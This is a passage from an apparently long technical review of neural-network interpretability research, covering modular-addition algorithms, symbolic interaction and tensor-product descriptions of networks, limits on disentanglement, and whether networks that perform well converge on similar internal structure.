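Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a transformer whose attention could not vary with the input. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this model's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The clock formula was the better fit for a standard transformer. They suggest that the two models differ because the clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. When they gradually reduced the influence of learned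 attention, the networks switched from the clock to the pizza.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, had number vectors that formed clean circles by the researchers' strict standard. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

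*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later cast doubt on the distinction. The researchers examined two of the original networks, one supposedly using the clock algorithm and the other the pizza algorithm. In both, the inputs to neurons with the same frequency formed nearly identical flat discs, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. The researchers conclude that the clock, as Zhong's team described it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

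This correction affects the account of how the network combines a and b before its neurons act on them. Most of the 2023 evidence still holds, because both algorithms use the same kind of waves and score answers with cos(w(a + b − c)). But the correction shows that an explanation can pass demanding ablations and still have one step wrong.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a broader description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency favours a group of possible answers, and only the correct answer belongs to all the groups. On this account, the number of frequencies a network needs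 grows only with the logarithm of p, as it did in the networks they trained. Whether training finds one algorithm or several therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

### Addition in language models

Networks trained only on modular addition are very different from language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion weights. They tested sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models' accuracy ranged from 77 to 98%.

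All three models represented a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a helix. The circles complement one another as the frequencies did in the small network. The numbers 84 and 85 are less than 4 degrees apart on the circle of 100, 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10, and opposite each other on the circle of 2.

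To test whether the models use the helix, researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with those the helix predicts for the right number. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2 on average. Using the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.3, and using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

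In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for a and b to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this is the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the operation that produces the new helix. They also found that the helix for a + b had less influence on the answer in Llama than in GPT-J, and Llama may also use other methods. The evidence for the trigonometric representation is therefore strong, but the evidence for the algorithm is weaker.

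*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether language models add with an algorithm or with a "bag of heuristics", a phrase researchers have also used for Othello-GPT. The two views may partly describe the same neurons. Viewed on its own, a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 looks like a rule of thumb, but it also tracks a position on the circle of 10.

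*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that how engineers divide numbers into tokens determines whether models trained from scratch on addition develop this wave-based (Fourier) structure. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation a model learns varies with the optimizer, the procedure that updates its weights.

A language model may also use different mathematics from what the question suggests. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about hours, days and months in two steps. To find the month five months after October, it first adds in base 10, getting 10 + 5 = 15, and then converts the total to a month, March. The study traced the addition to 28 neurons that work with waves of several periods. A researcher who looked only for the more obvious method, counting around a circle of 12, would probably have missed them.

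## Symbolic descriptions fitted to ordinary networks

Researchers worked out how networks do modular addition by studying a few small networks closely. Two other research programmes start with a simple formula made of discrete, symbol-like parts and test how well it fits many ordinary networks. Both report close fits and conclude that something like symbols emerges in training without anyone designing it. We learn less about the networks from a close fit if the same formula could fit many other things too.

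### Interactions between parts of an input

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University divides an input into parts, such as words or image patches. The researchers then mask some of the parts, which means replacing them with a neutral value, and record the network's output. The interaction of a set S of parts is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(x_T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. Here |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts in S and T, and v(x_T) is the output when everything outside T is masked. The definition comes from game theory, where it measures what a group of players achieves beyond what the smaller groups within it achieve.

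*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose a network gives that meaning the following scores.

| Visible words | Output | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "hand" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.7 |

Neither word adds much to the score alone, so most of the score comes from the pair. Masking either word would remove the pair's 1.7, so the interaction works like a logical AND. The group calls strong interactions like this symbolic concepts.

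The interactions add up to 2.0, the network's full output, but they would add up for any function, even one with random outputs. An input with ten parts has 1,024 masked versions, and one can calculate the 1,024 interactions from the network's outputs on those versions, or the outputs from the interactions. Li and Zhang acknowledge that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation", so they look for other evidence. If a network uses concepts, they argue, a few interactions should account for nearly all of its output (sparsity), and the same ones should recur across inputs and across networks (transfer).

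The experiments used small networks trained on tabular data, images and 3D shapes. An interaction counted as strong if it was more than 5% as strong as the strongest one, and each input had only about 20 to 80 strong interactions. With a cutoff of 10%, a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered at least 60 to 80% of the strong ones in inputs of the same class. Between networks trained on the same task, the overlap in interactions ranged from about 50 to 95% and was highest for the strongest ones. Random sets of interactions overlapped by less than 5%.

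That random baseline is too easy to beat. Trained networks tend to rely on interactions among only a few parts, and few such interactions are possible. Ten parts form only 55 sets of one or two. If two networks each had 40 strong interactions drawn at random from these 55, they would share about 73% of them, whereas two random draws of 40 from all 1,024 possible sets would share about 4%. A fairer baseline would use random interactions with the same numbers of parts as the real ones.

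Li and Zhang report a more persuasive result. When they trained networks on data with random label errors, a list of common interactions covered much less of what the networks used. Transfer between inputs therefore depends at least partly on what a network has learned.

### Conditions for sparsity

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out to prove that sparsity is what we should expect. They assume three things:

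1. Interactions between more than some maximum number of parts have no effect.
2. On average, the output never falls as more parts become visible.
3. On average, masking parts doesn't lower the output too steeply. If the number of visible parts falls from m to m′, at least (m′/m)^p of the output must remain. With p = 1, half the parts must keep at least half the output, and with p = 2, at least a quarter.

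The proof works with averages. Let A_k be the total effect of all interactions between k parts, and C(m, k) the number of ways to choose k parts from m. If m of the n parts are visible, a particular set of k parts is fully visible with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k). The average output, measured from the fully masked input, is therefore

ū(m) = Σ A_k C(m, k) / C(n, k)

Limits on how the average output can change therefore limit the totals A_k, which in turn restrict how many interactions can be strong. Suppose there are ten parts, which form 252 sets of five. The interactions for these sets total 4, and one counts as strong if it is at least 0.1 in size. If all of them are positive, at most 40 can be strong. But positive and negative interactions can cancel. If only a tenth of their combined strength remains after cancellation, the limit rises to 400, which is more than the number of sets and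 therefore restricts nothing.

The three conditions do not rule out such cancellation, so researchers have to measure it. This requires calculating all the interactions, after which they could count the strong ones directly. The proof helps explain why sparsity is common, but it cannot guarantee sparsity in a network nobody has examined.

The conditions seem fairly realistic for ordinary tasks. Ren and colleagues tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights on 1,000 sentences, masking words and using ten words per sentence as the parts. The second condition held for 85 to 90% of sentences, and p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The models averaged 29 to 51 strong interactions per sentence, well below the calculated limits of 184 to 293. The first condition was easy to meet here because the researchers set the maximum at nine parts out of ten, which excluded only one interaction. Sentences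 that failed the second condition averaged more strong interactions, 43 to 80, but that was still a small share of the 1,024 possible.

Ren and colleagues list some cases where sparsity fails. One is a network whose output is the sine of the sum of its inputs. A network that used trigonometry to add many numbers would therefore have no short list of interactions, even though people could understand its method. Another is an OR rule, such as outputting 1 whenever at least one of three blue patches is visible. Each patch then has an interaction of 1, each pair −1 and the trio 1, so this one-sentence rule becomes seven interactions. With ten patches, it would become 1,023.

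### Adding OR interactions

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, describe each network with both AND and OR interactions and replace the three conditions with two. The average output must rise as more parts become visible, and it must rise smoothly. They no longer need to limit the number of parts in an interaction.

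Their support for the new conditions is partly numerical. They generated 10,000 random sequences of average outputs that met both conditions, calculated a limit for each, and reported the 95th percentile of those limits. The limits also depend on how much cancels. More than a tenth of the combined strength remained after cancellation in about 97% of inputs to language models and 87% of inputs to image classifiers.

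The experiments covered image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The models averaged between 10 and 79 strong interactions per input, out of one or two thousand possible, and the number did not depend much on the model's size. The 100 strongest interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in the outputs across all masked versions of the inputs.

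The fitting procedure favours this result, because many combinations of AND and OR interactions reproduce the same outputs, and Zhang and colleagues choose the one with the least total strength that stays within a small error. But no choice of combination would compress a thousand random outputs into a hundred numbers, so the networks must respond to masking in a fairly simple way.

But a simple response does not show that a network has learned concepts. A network that scored each word separately and added the scores would need only ten interactions for ten words, even though it never considered any words together. Li and Zhang found something similar when they trained classifiers on pictures where all the birds were blue and all the backgrounds red. The networks could rely on colour, and interactions between several patches became weak. Li and Zhang count this as a failure to learn concepts,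 even though such a network could be described very briefly. Measuring how much the single-part effects explain on their own would be a useful check on the 99.7%.

### The choice of parts and masks

An interaction also depends on how inputs are masked. If a different masking value raised the score for "hand" alone from 0.2 to 0.9, the interaction between "green" and "hand" would fall from 1.7 to 1.0 with no change to the network. Li and Zhang masked photographs with average values, handwritten digits with zeros, and parts of 3D shapes by moving their points to the centre. These choices are reasonable, but they produce inputs unlike any in the networks' training data. In related work on measuring the importance of inputs, the group chose masking values using sparsity. Using the same values as evidence of sparsity would be circular.

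People also choose which parts of the input to analyze. For language models, Zhang and colleagues picked ten meaningful words or phrases by hand. For images, they took the ten blocks with the largest average activation and left the rest of the picture visible. In one test of transfer, they divided faces into nine labelled components, such as the nose and the left eye. A list of 100 interactions then covered 83% of the strong interactions in pictures of people wearing glasses. People supplied the concepts of nose and eyes before the analysis began, so the network contributes only the way it combines them.

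Some of the combinations are easy to name, like "green hand", but others are hard to match to a concept. In a classifier of 3D shapes, for example, the combination of a motorbike's handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered the score for "motorbike". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the phrases a language model learns may differ from human intuition, and that interactions are only one possible way to represent what a network does.

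The calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on every masked input would have the same interactions, however different they were inside. The description can therefore have behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness. Interactions belong to the whole network and not to particular neurons, which Zhang and colleagues consider an advantage because it makes interactions comparable across models. But it also means that one cannot tell from the interactions whether a network has an internal part for "green hand".

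### Interactions during training

In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked how interactions changed during training in image, text and 3D-shape classifiers. Before training, most of the interaction strength came from medium-sized sets of parts. This may be partly because there are more sets of that size. Ten parts, for example, form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. Early training removed most of these interactions and strengthened the ones between few parts. Later, the networks learned interactions between more and more parts, starting around the time the gap between training and test loss began to widen.

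They explain this by treating randomness in the weights as noise that fades during training. An interaction between k parts is calculated by adding and subtracting 2^k outputs, so if each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the interaction's noise has variance 2^k σ². For ten parts, the typical error is 32 times the error in a single output. Interactions between many parts are therefore unreliable until the noise is low.

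The predicted mixture of small and large interactions closely matched the observed one throughout the later phase. However, the researchers chose the noise level at each point in training to give the best match, and they took the final interactions from the trained network. The agreement therefore supports their account of the order in which interactions appear, but less strongly than a prediction made in advance would.

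Zhang and colleagues also tested which interactions carry over to new data by training two copies of a classifier on separate halves of a dataset and checking which interactions appeared in both. The copies shared more than 70% of the strength of single-part interactions, compared with about a third for interactions between six parts. *Technical Report* (2025), which divides training into three phases instead of two, adds that the complex interactions learned late often generalise poorly, so the test loss levels off. Interactions are therefore useful as a sign of overfitting, whether or not they are concepts.

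### Fillers and roles

The second programme studies activations inside the network. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a sum of word vectors ignores word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. A network that tells them apart must somehow bind each word to its position.

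A tensor product representation does this by multiplication. One of the co-authors introduced it in 1987 as a way for networks to handle symbols. Each element of a structure (a filler) and each position (a role) has a vector. Binding a filler f to a role r means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table written f ⊗ r. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

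Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), ignoring the verb. For "cats chase dogs", the first column of the summed table is (2, 1) and the second is (1, 3). For "dogs chase cats", the columns are swapped. Adding the word vectors without roles gives (3, 4) for both sentences.

A real network's activations need not look this tidy, so McCoy and colleagues allow an extra step that stretches, rotates and shifts the table into a vector of the right size:

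encoding = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here W is a matrix and b a list of constants. A network could fit this formula exactly without having a single readable neuron.

### Reversing a list

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. An earlier version appeared in 2019 in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations*. Their main example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and the other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector. The method works as follows:

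1. Train the network normally. All ten copies reversed every test list correctly.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a guess about how the network labels positions.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's.
4. On new lists, give the decoder the formula's output in place of the encoder's, and count how often it still writes the whole reversed list correctly.

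The table shows five role schemes, using the letter M in the list Q M Z C as an example.

| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles | Result on reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Second from left, third from right | 21 | At least 99.98% correct |
| Right to left | Third from right | 6 | Nearly as good |
| Left to right | Second from left | 6 | Poor |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 | Worse than both directions |
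| No positions | Present | 1 | Poor |

The good fit is more convincing because other role schemes fit less well. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles record the same information and give the formula equal flexibility, but only right-to-left roles fit well, which is natural for a network that must write the last letter first. The scheme with 729 roles fits less well than the best scheme despite having far more adjustable numbers. The fitting also never uses the decoder or the correct answers, unlike the overly flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained to make networks follow an algorithm.

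McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network on copying, reversing and interleaving. Roles defined by position from both ends gave an average accuracy of at least 97% in every case. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, the scheme without positions also worked fairly well. Networks seem to encode position mainly when the task depends on it.

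### Symbolic structure in language models

McCoy and colleagues studied the vector that seven language models produce at the full stop after a sentence or list. They expected this vector to summarise the preceding words. They trained a separate decoder to recover the text from the vector, then gave the decoder the formula's version of the vector instead. This worked perfectly on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet".

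On more complicated sentences, the decoder did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it recovered 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues think that the model contains a noisy version of the structure that the formula expresses exactly. This is plausible, but the decoder only has to reproduce the sentence, so the apparent noise might be information that the model uses for something else, such as predicting what comes next.

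A separately trained decoder also cannot show that the language model itself uses the structure. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS do arithmetic, solve logic problems, work out the results of short Python programs and rewrite sentences. For the parts of the input that varied, they replaced the model's activations at every token and layer with the formula's output. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

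They could also edit one element at a time. To move "polite" from the object to the subject of a sentence, they subtracted the vectors for "polite" as an object adjective and added those for "polite" as a subject adjective. GPT-OSS then usually rewrote the sentence as if it had read "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 changed its answer from −14 to −34. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

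These edits are much stronger evidence about the computation than the interactions are, because the model had to produce the new answer from altered activations. Changing which word fills a position worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's own activations, but moving a word to another position worked much less well unless they also edited later tokens. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread across the sentence.

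### Combinations the formula has not seen

A close fit alone does not show that a network combines fillers with roles. The network might instead store unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues built such a network, with a random vector for every pair, and DISCOVER fitted it well because the formula was flexible enough to memorise the pairs.

Testing on new pairs distinguishes the two possibilities. A formula fitted without any example of C in third place can produce the right vector for that pair only if the network represents C and third place consistently. DISCOVER succeeded at this on a network built from tensor products but failed completely on the network with random vectors.

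McCoy and colleagues ran the same test on the trained networks. Their baseline is a decoder that is given the missing letters or words and orders them at random, so it would be right one time in six with three unseen pairs and half the time with two. Almost all the networks did much better, but one exception was GPT-OSS on arithmetic. With two unseen pairs, accuracy in the runs used to tune the method was 43% for arithmetic and at least 94% for the other tasks. Arithmetic used only the numbers from −9 to 9, so the formula had few examples to generalise from, but the model may also represent a number differently when multiplying it.

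The test needed a penalty that favors formulas that use few dimensions. In the full-stop vectors of three language models, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. The result still holds, because a penalty cannot supply the right vector for a pair if the network has no consistent pattern. But the failure without the penalty shows that a very accurate fit can easily miss the structure it is supposed to reveal.

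Comparisons with untrained networks would help too, since some of the structure may come from the architecture. The simplest network in the study joins the letters' vectors end to end and multiplies the joined vector by a matrix. Before the nonlinearity, the result is a sum of vectors, one for each letter in its position. This is exactly a tensor product representation with left-to-right roles, even if the weights are random. The argument doesn't extend to recurrent networks or transformers, where position enters in more complicated ways. An experimenter could measure the architecture's contribution by training only a decoder on top of an untrained encoder and then applying DISCOVER.

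### From structure to computation

McCoy and colleagues limit their claim to the structure of the activations and do not say that networks actually calculate tensor products. They compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how it grows. The formula also does not identify one particular code, because several other proposals for binding symbols in vectors are special cases of it. The roles are uncertain too, because a network that counted positions only from the left would also fit a scheme that counts from both ends. The formula could ignore the extra information.

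The researchers also supplied the roles, for tasks simple enough that a short program could do them perfectly. Similarly, the multiplication network's structure became visible only once someone put the numbers in the right order. Nobody has a list of the right roles for a conversation or an essay, so a network that handles these could have symbolic structure that is still very hard to read.

People who understand "purple" and "walrus" can understand "purple walrus" the first time they hear it. McCoy and colleagues cite many studies in which networks do badly at this kind of recombination, which is puzzling because a system built from fillers and roles should do it easily. In one study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise only the combinations a network has seen,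 so its representations of those could be perfectly systematic while a new combination has no proper representation.

This complicates a debate about human minds. Griffiths, Lake, McCoy and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks can combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly, so these abilities are weaker evidence that people think with symbols. But if the networks have learned an approximate symbol system of their own, the abilities may be better evidence of symbols than that argument suggests. McCoy and colleagues favour a middle position, in which networks approach symbol systems but never quite become them.

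## Whether good performance fixes the internal structure

Two earlier results make it doubtful that good performance guarantees an orderly internal structure, so we may have to inspect a network to know whether it has one. Networks can do modular addition in somewhat different ways, and rotating a layer of AlexNet removed most of its concept detectors without changing its predictions. But these results don't show how much the internal structure can vary among networks that perform well. Good performance might determine everything except the choice of axes, or it might determine very little.

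### Factors that the data cannot identify

Suppose pictures of a lamp vary only in the lamp's size and brightness. Researchers call these factors of variation, and call a representation "disentangled" if it keeps each factor in a separate number. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can reliably find such a representation from the pictures alone without assumptions about both the model and the data.

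A small example shows why. Let z₁ be the lamp's size and z₂ its brightness, each measured from its average. Suppose they are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives

u = 0.71(z₁ + z₂)

v = 0.71(z₂ − z₁)

The probability of any pair of values depends only on z₁² + z₂², its squared distance from the centre. Rotation does not change that distance, so u² + v² = z₁² + z₂², and u and v are also independent standard Gaussians.

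Two programs could make lamp pictures. One picks a size and a brightness at random. The other picks u and v at random and converts them into a size and a brightness. Both produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, but raising u by 1 makes the lamp both bigger and brighter, by 0.71 each. The pictures contain no evidence of which program made them, so a learner trained only on the pictures has no basis for choosing whether to separate size from brightness or u from v.

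The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. If size and brightness were uniformly distributed, one could convert each into a Gaussian factor, rotate the pair, and convert back. The conversion is needed because rotating the uniform factors directly would turn a square of equally likely values into a diamond, and the difference would be detectable in the data. Infinitely many transformations like this make every new factor depend on all the old ones while leaving the data looking exactly the same.

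Disentanglement can still work in practice if a method's built-in biases happen to suit the data. The privileged basis of an MLP block is a built-in bias, since it singles out some axes where the data may not. The theorem implies only that the bias must come from something other than the data.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing preferences worked. They trained more than 12,000 autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a few numbers (here, ten) and then rebuild it. They used six methods meant to separate the factors, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, on seven collections of simple pictures whose true factors were known. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, a lucky run with bad settings scored higher than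 an unlucky run with good ones.

Researchers can't use disentanglement scores to pick out the good runs on new data, because the scores require the true factors, which are unknown there. Measures that don't require them, such as how accurately the network rebuilds the pictures, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings that had worked well on one collection of pictures matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another in only 59.3% of trials. This fell to 54.9% when the researchers also switched to a different disentanglement score.

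*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, notes that the scores are not always consistent about what counts as disentangled. Networks with higher scores also did not reliably need fewer examples to learn new tasks. This is weak evidence against the usefulness of disentanglement, though, because few of these networks were well disentangled.

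### What labels add

The theorem applies to learners that see only the data. Class labels provide extra information, and Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that under certain conditions this is enough to recover the factors up to a linear map. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers. The proof assumes that:

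1. Each example comes from a hidden list of d factors, z, which is a point on a sphere.
2. Each class c has a central point v_c on the sphere, and its examples cluster around that point with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). A larger κ means a tighter cluster.
3. The central points are varied enough to span the whole space, which takes at least d + 1 classes.
4. Different factors always produce different data.
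5. The network turns each input x into d numbers, f(x), applies a linear classifier to them, and reaches the lowest possible loss.

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones. If all classes are equally common, the true log-odds of class c against class a are κ(v_c − v_a) · z. The network's log-odds are β(w_c − w_a) · f(x), where w_c and w_a are the classifier's weights for the two classes and β is a learned scale. Setting the two equal for d suitable pairs of classes gives d linear equations, and solving them shows that f(x) is a fixed matrix times z. A network that predicts the class probabilities exactly therefore also encodes where each photo lies among the classes.

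In practice, training doesn't always make the factors linearly recoverable from the network's output. In simulations with 100 classes, a linear readout of the output explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors when there were 5 of them, but 82.1% when there were 20. With 5 factors and much tighter clusters, it explained only 65.5%. The data met the assumptions in all these cases. Tight clusters may be hard because nearly every example then belongs to its class with near certainty, and the small differences in odds that locate it become difficult to learn. When the data broke an assumption because the clusters were Gaussian, the readout still explained 99.6%, though with another distribution it explained 85.4%.

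The researchers also trained classifiers on pictures of simple objects to predict only the object's category. In one collection, the size read linearly from the network had a correlation of 0.99 with the object's true size, compared with 0.21 for the size read from the raw pixels. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because such collections show each shape at every size. Size therefore has no effect on the odds of each category, and a perfect classifier could discard it. Some of the information may survive because the network never removes it. This test had no untrained network, which would have been a useful comparison. Reizinger and colleagues did include one in a test on ImageNet photographs. Trained networks represented most of the properties that people had annotated, but some, such as whether a photo was unusually dark, were readable even without training.

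Recovering the factors up to a linear map helps people interpret a network, but only partly. Someone with labelled examples could train a linear probe to read each factor, and could change one factor by adding a vector to the activations. But a 45-degree rotation is a linear map, so the theorem allows a network in which every neuron mixes size with brightness. A linear map can also make factors hard to separate. If two neurons compute z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 1.1z₂, then multiplying their difference by ten gives z₂, but also multiplies any noise in that difference by ten. The theorem also covers only the layer just before the classifier, so it doesn't constrain how earlier layers compute that layer's activations.

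*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the popular idea that networks represent concepts linearly as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. A representation and its rotated version can count as the same for someone who trains probes, but not for someone who reads individual neurons.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

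Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, looked at whole networks instead of one layer. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. A neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so a person can see how the neuron responds to every input.

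Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose the most interesting as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that generated them to make the next generation. The algorithm started with very small networks and gradually added neurons and connections. Users had no set target, and one picture they eventually found was of a skull.

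Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull image by gradient descent. The two networks produce images that look identical, but their neurons represent the skull differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output.

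The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In an evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained skull network distorted the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. The published figures show selected examples, but the researchers also released the results for every weight.

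*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. Suppose a network has to draw eyes at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. It could compute the distance from the middle, |x|, and draw an eye wherever this equals 0.5, or it could store the two positions separately. Both methods produce the same drawing, but changing the 0.5 in the first would move both eyes symmetrically, while changing one position in the second would move only one eye.

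Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was just as orderly along other axes by redrawing each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The patterns looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than in the evolved network. Changing weights along random directions also gave orderly variations in the evolved network and distortions in the trained one. These results make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation for the disorder, though they don't rule out every possible change of axes. The unusual activation functions in these networks don't explain it either, because networks that used only ReLU were also disorderly.

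Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. It succeeded, but its networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. How a network arrives at a picture may therefore matter more than which algorithm is used. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found a skull, and later generations built on that symmetry, whereas a network that has to match a finished skull can learn each side separately.

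Other researchers have made gradient descent produce more orderly networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's wiring, randomised its other weights and retrained it. Many of the resulting patterns were symmetric. They also pruned ordinary networks by removing neurons that duplicated others. To score the results, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. Their pruned networks passed this test for some weights, while networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods passed for none. The score peaked at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture.

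Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. During training, a small autoencoder tries to compress the activation patterns of the main network, which minimises

loss = task loss + λ × compression error

λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly produced nearly the same picture, but its neurons were visibly more regular. The method also helped a transformer learn to divide modulo 97. The typical run took about 79,000 training steps to generalise with weight decay alone, and about a twelfth as many with the autoencoder added. This comparison counts only the transformer's training steps, not the computation used to train the autoencoder. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull study. The new result suggests that gradient descent can reach orderly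 solutions, but that the task loss may do little to favour them.

### From one picture to a large model

The skull refutes the claim that identical behaviour requires identical structure, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. A network that draws one picture is trained on every pixel it will have to produce, so it doesn't need to generalise. It can store the two sides of a skull separately without losing accuracy. A language model constantly has to process sentences it hasn't seen, and a reusable rule will work better for this than a separate rule for each case. Weight decay similarly pushed the modular addition networks towards a general rule.

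Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetric. They also acknowledge that transformers differ from their small networks in ways that could make the problem better or worse.

Kumar and colleagues' direct evidence about large models comes from inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. An image generator from 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one. Kumar and colleagues infer that the models had separate procedures for tasks that a single procedure could handle. They may be right, but a model with a single adding procedure might also fail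 if it processed the question about animals incorrectly. Nobody looked inside the models to check, and three trials are very few.

GPT-4 added up the animals correctly, but it might have either unified its procedures or learned enough separate ones to cover the common cases. As the skull example shows, we can't tell which from correct outputs alone. The Othello network's many local rules are better evidence of fracture because researchers found them inside the network, although the board they produce is readable.

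### Whether good models become alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a more hopeful view, proposing that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when they train on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the paper treats photographs and text as shadows of this kind.

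To measure convergence, the researchers give two models the same set of items and compare which items each model places close together. For each item, they list its k nearest neighbours in each model, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. If k is 5 and two of a harbour photo's neighbours appear on both lists, the photo scores 0.4. The overall score is the average over all items. Rotating a model's axes doesn't affect the score, because it leaves every item's neighbours the same.

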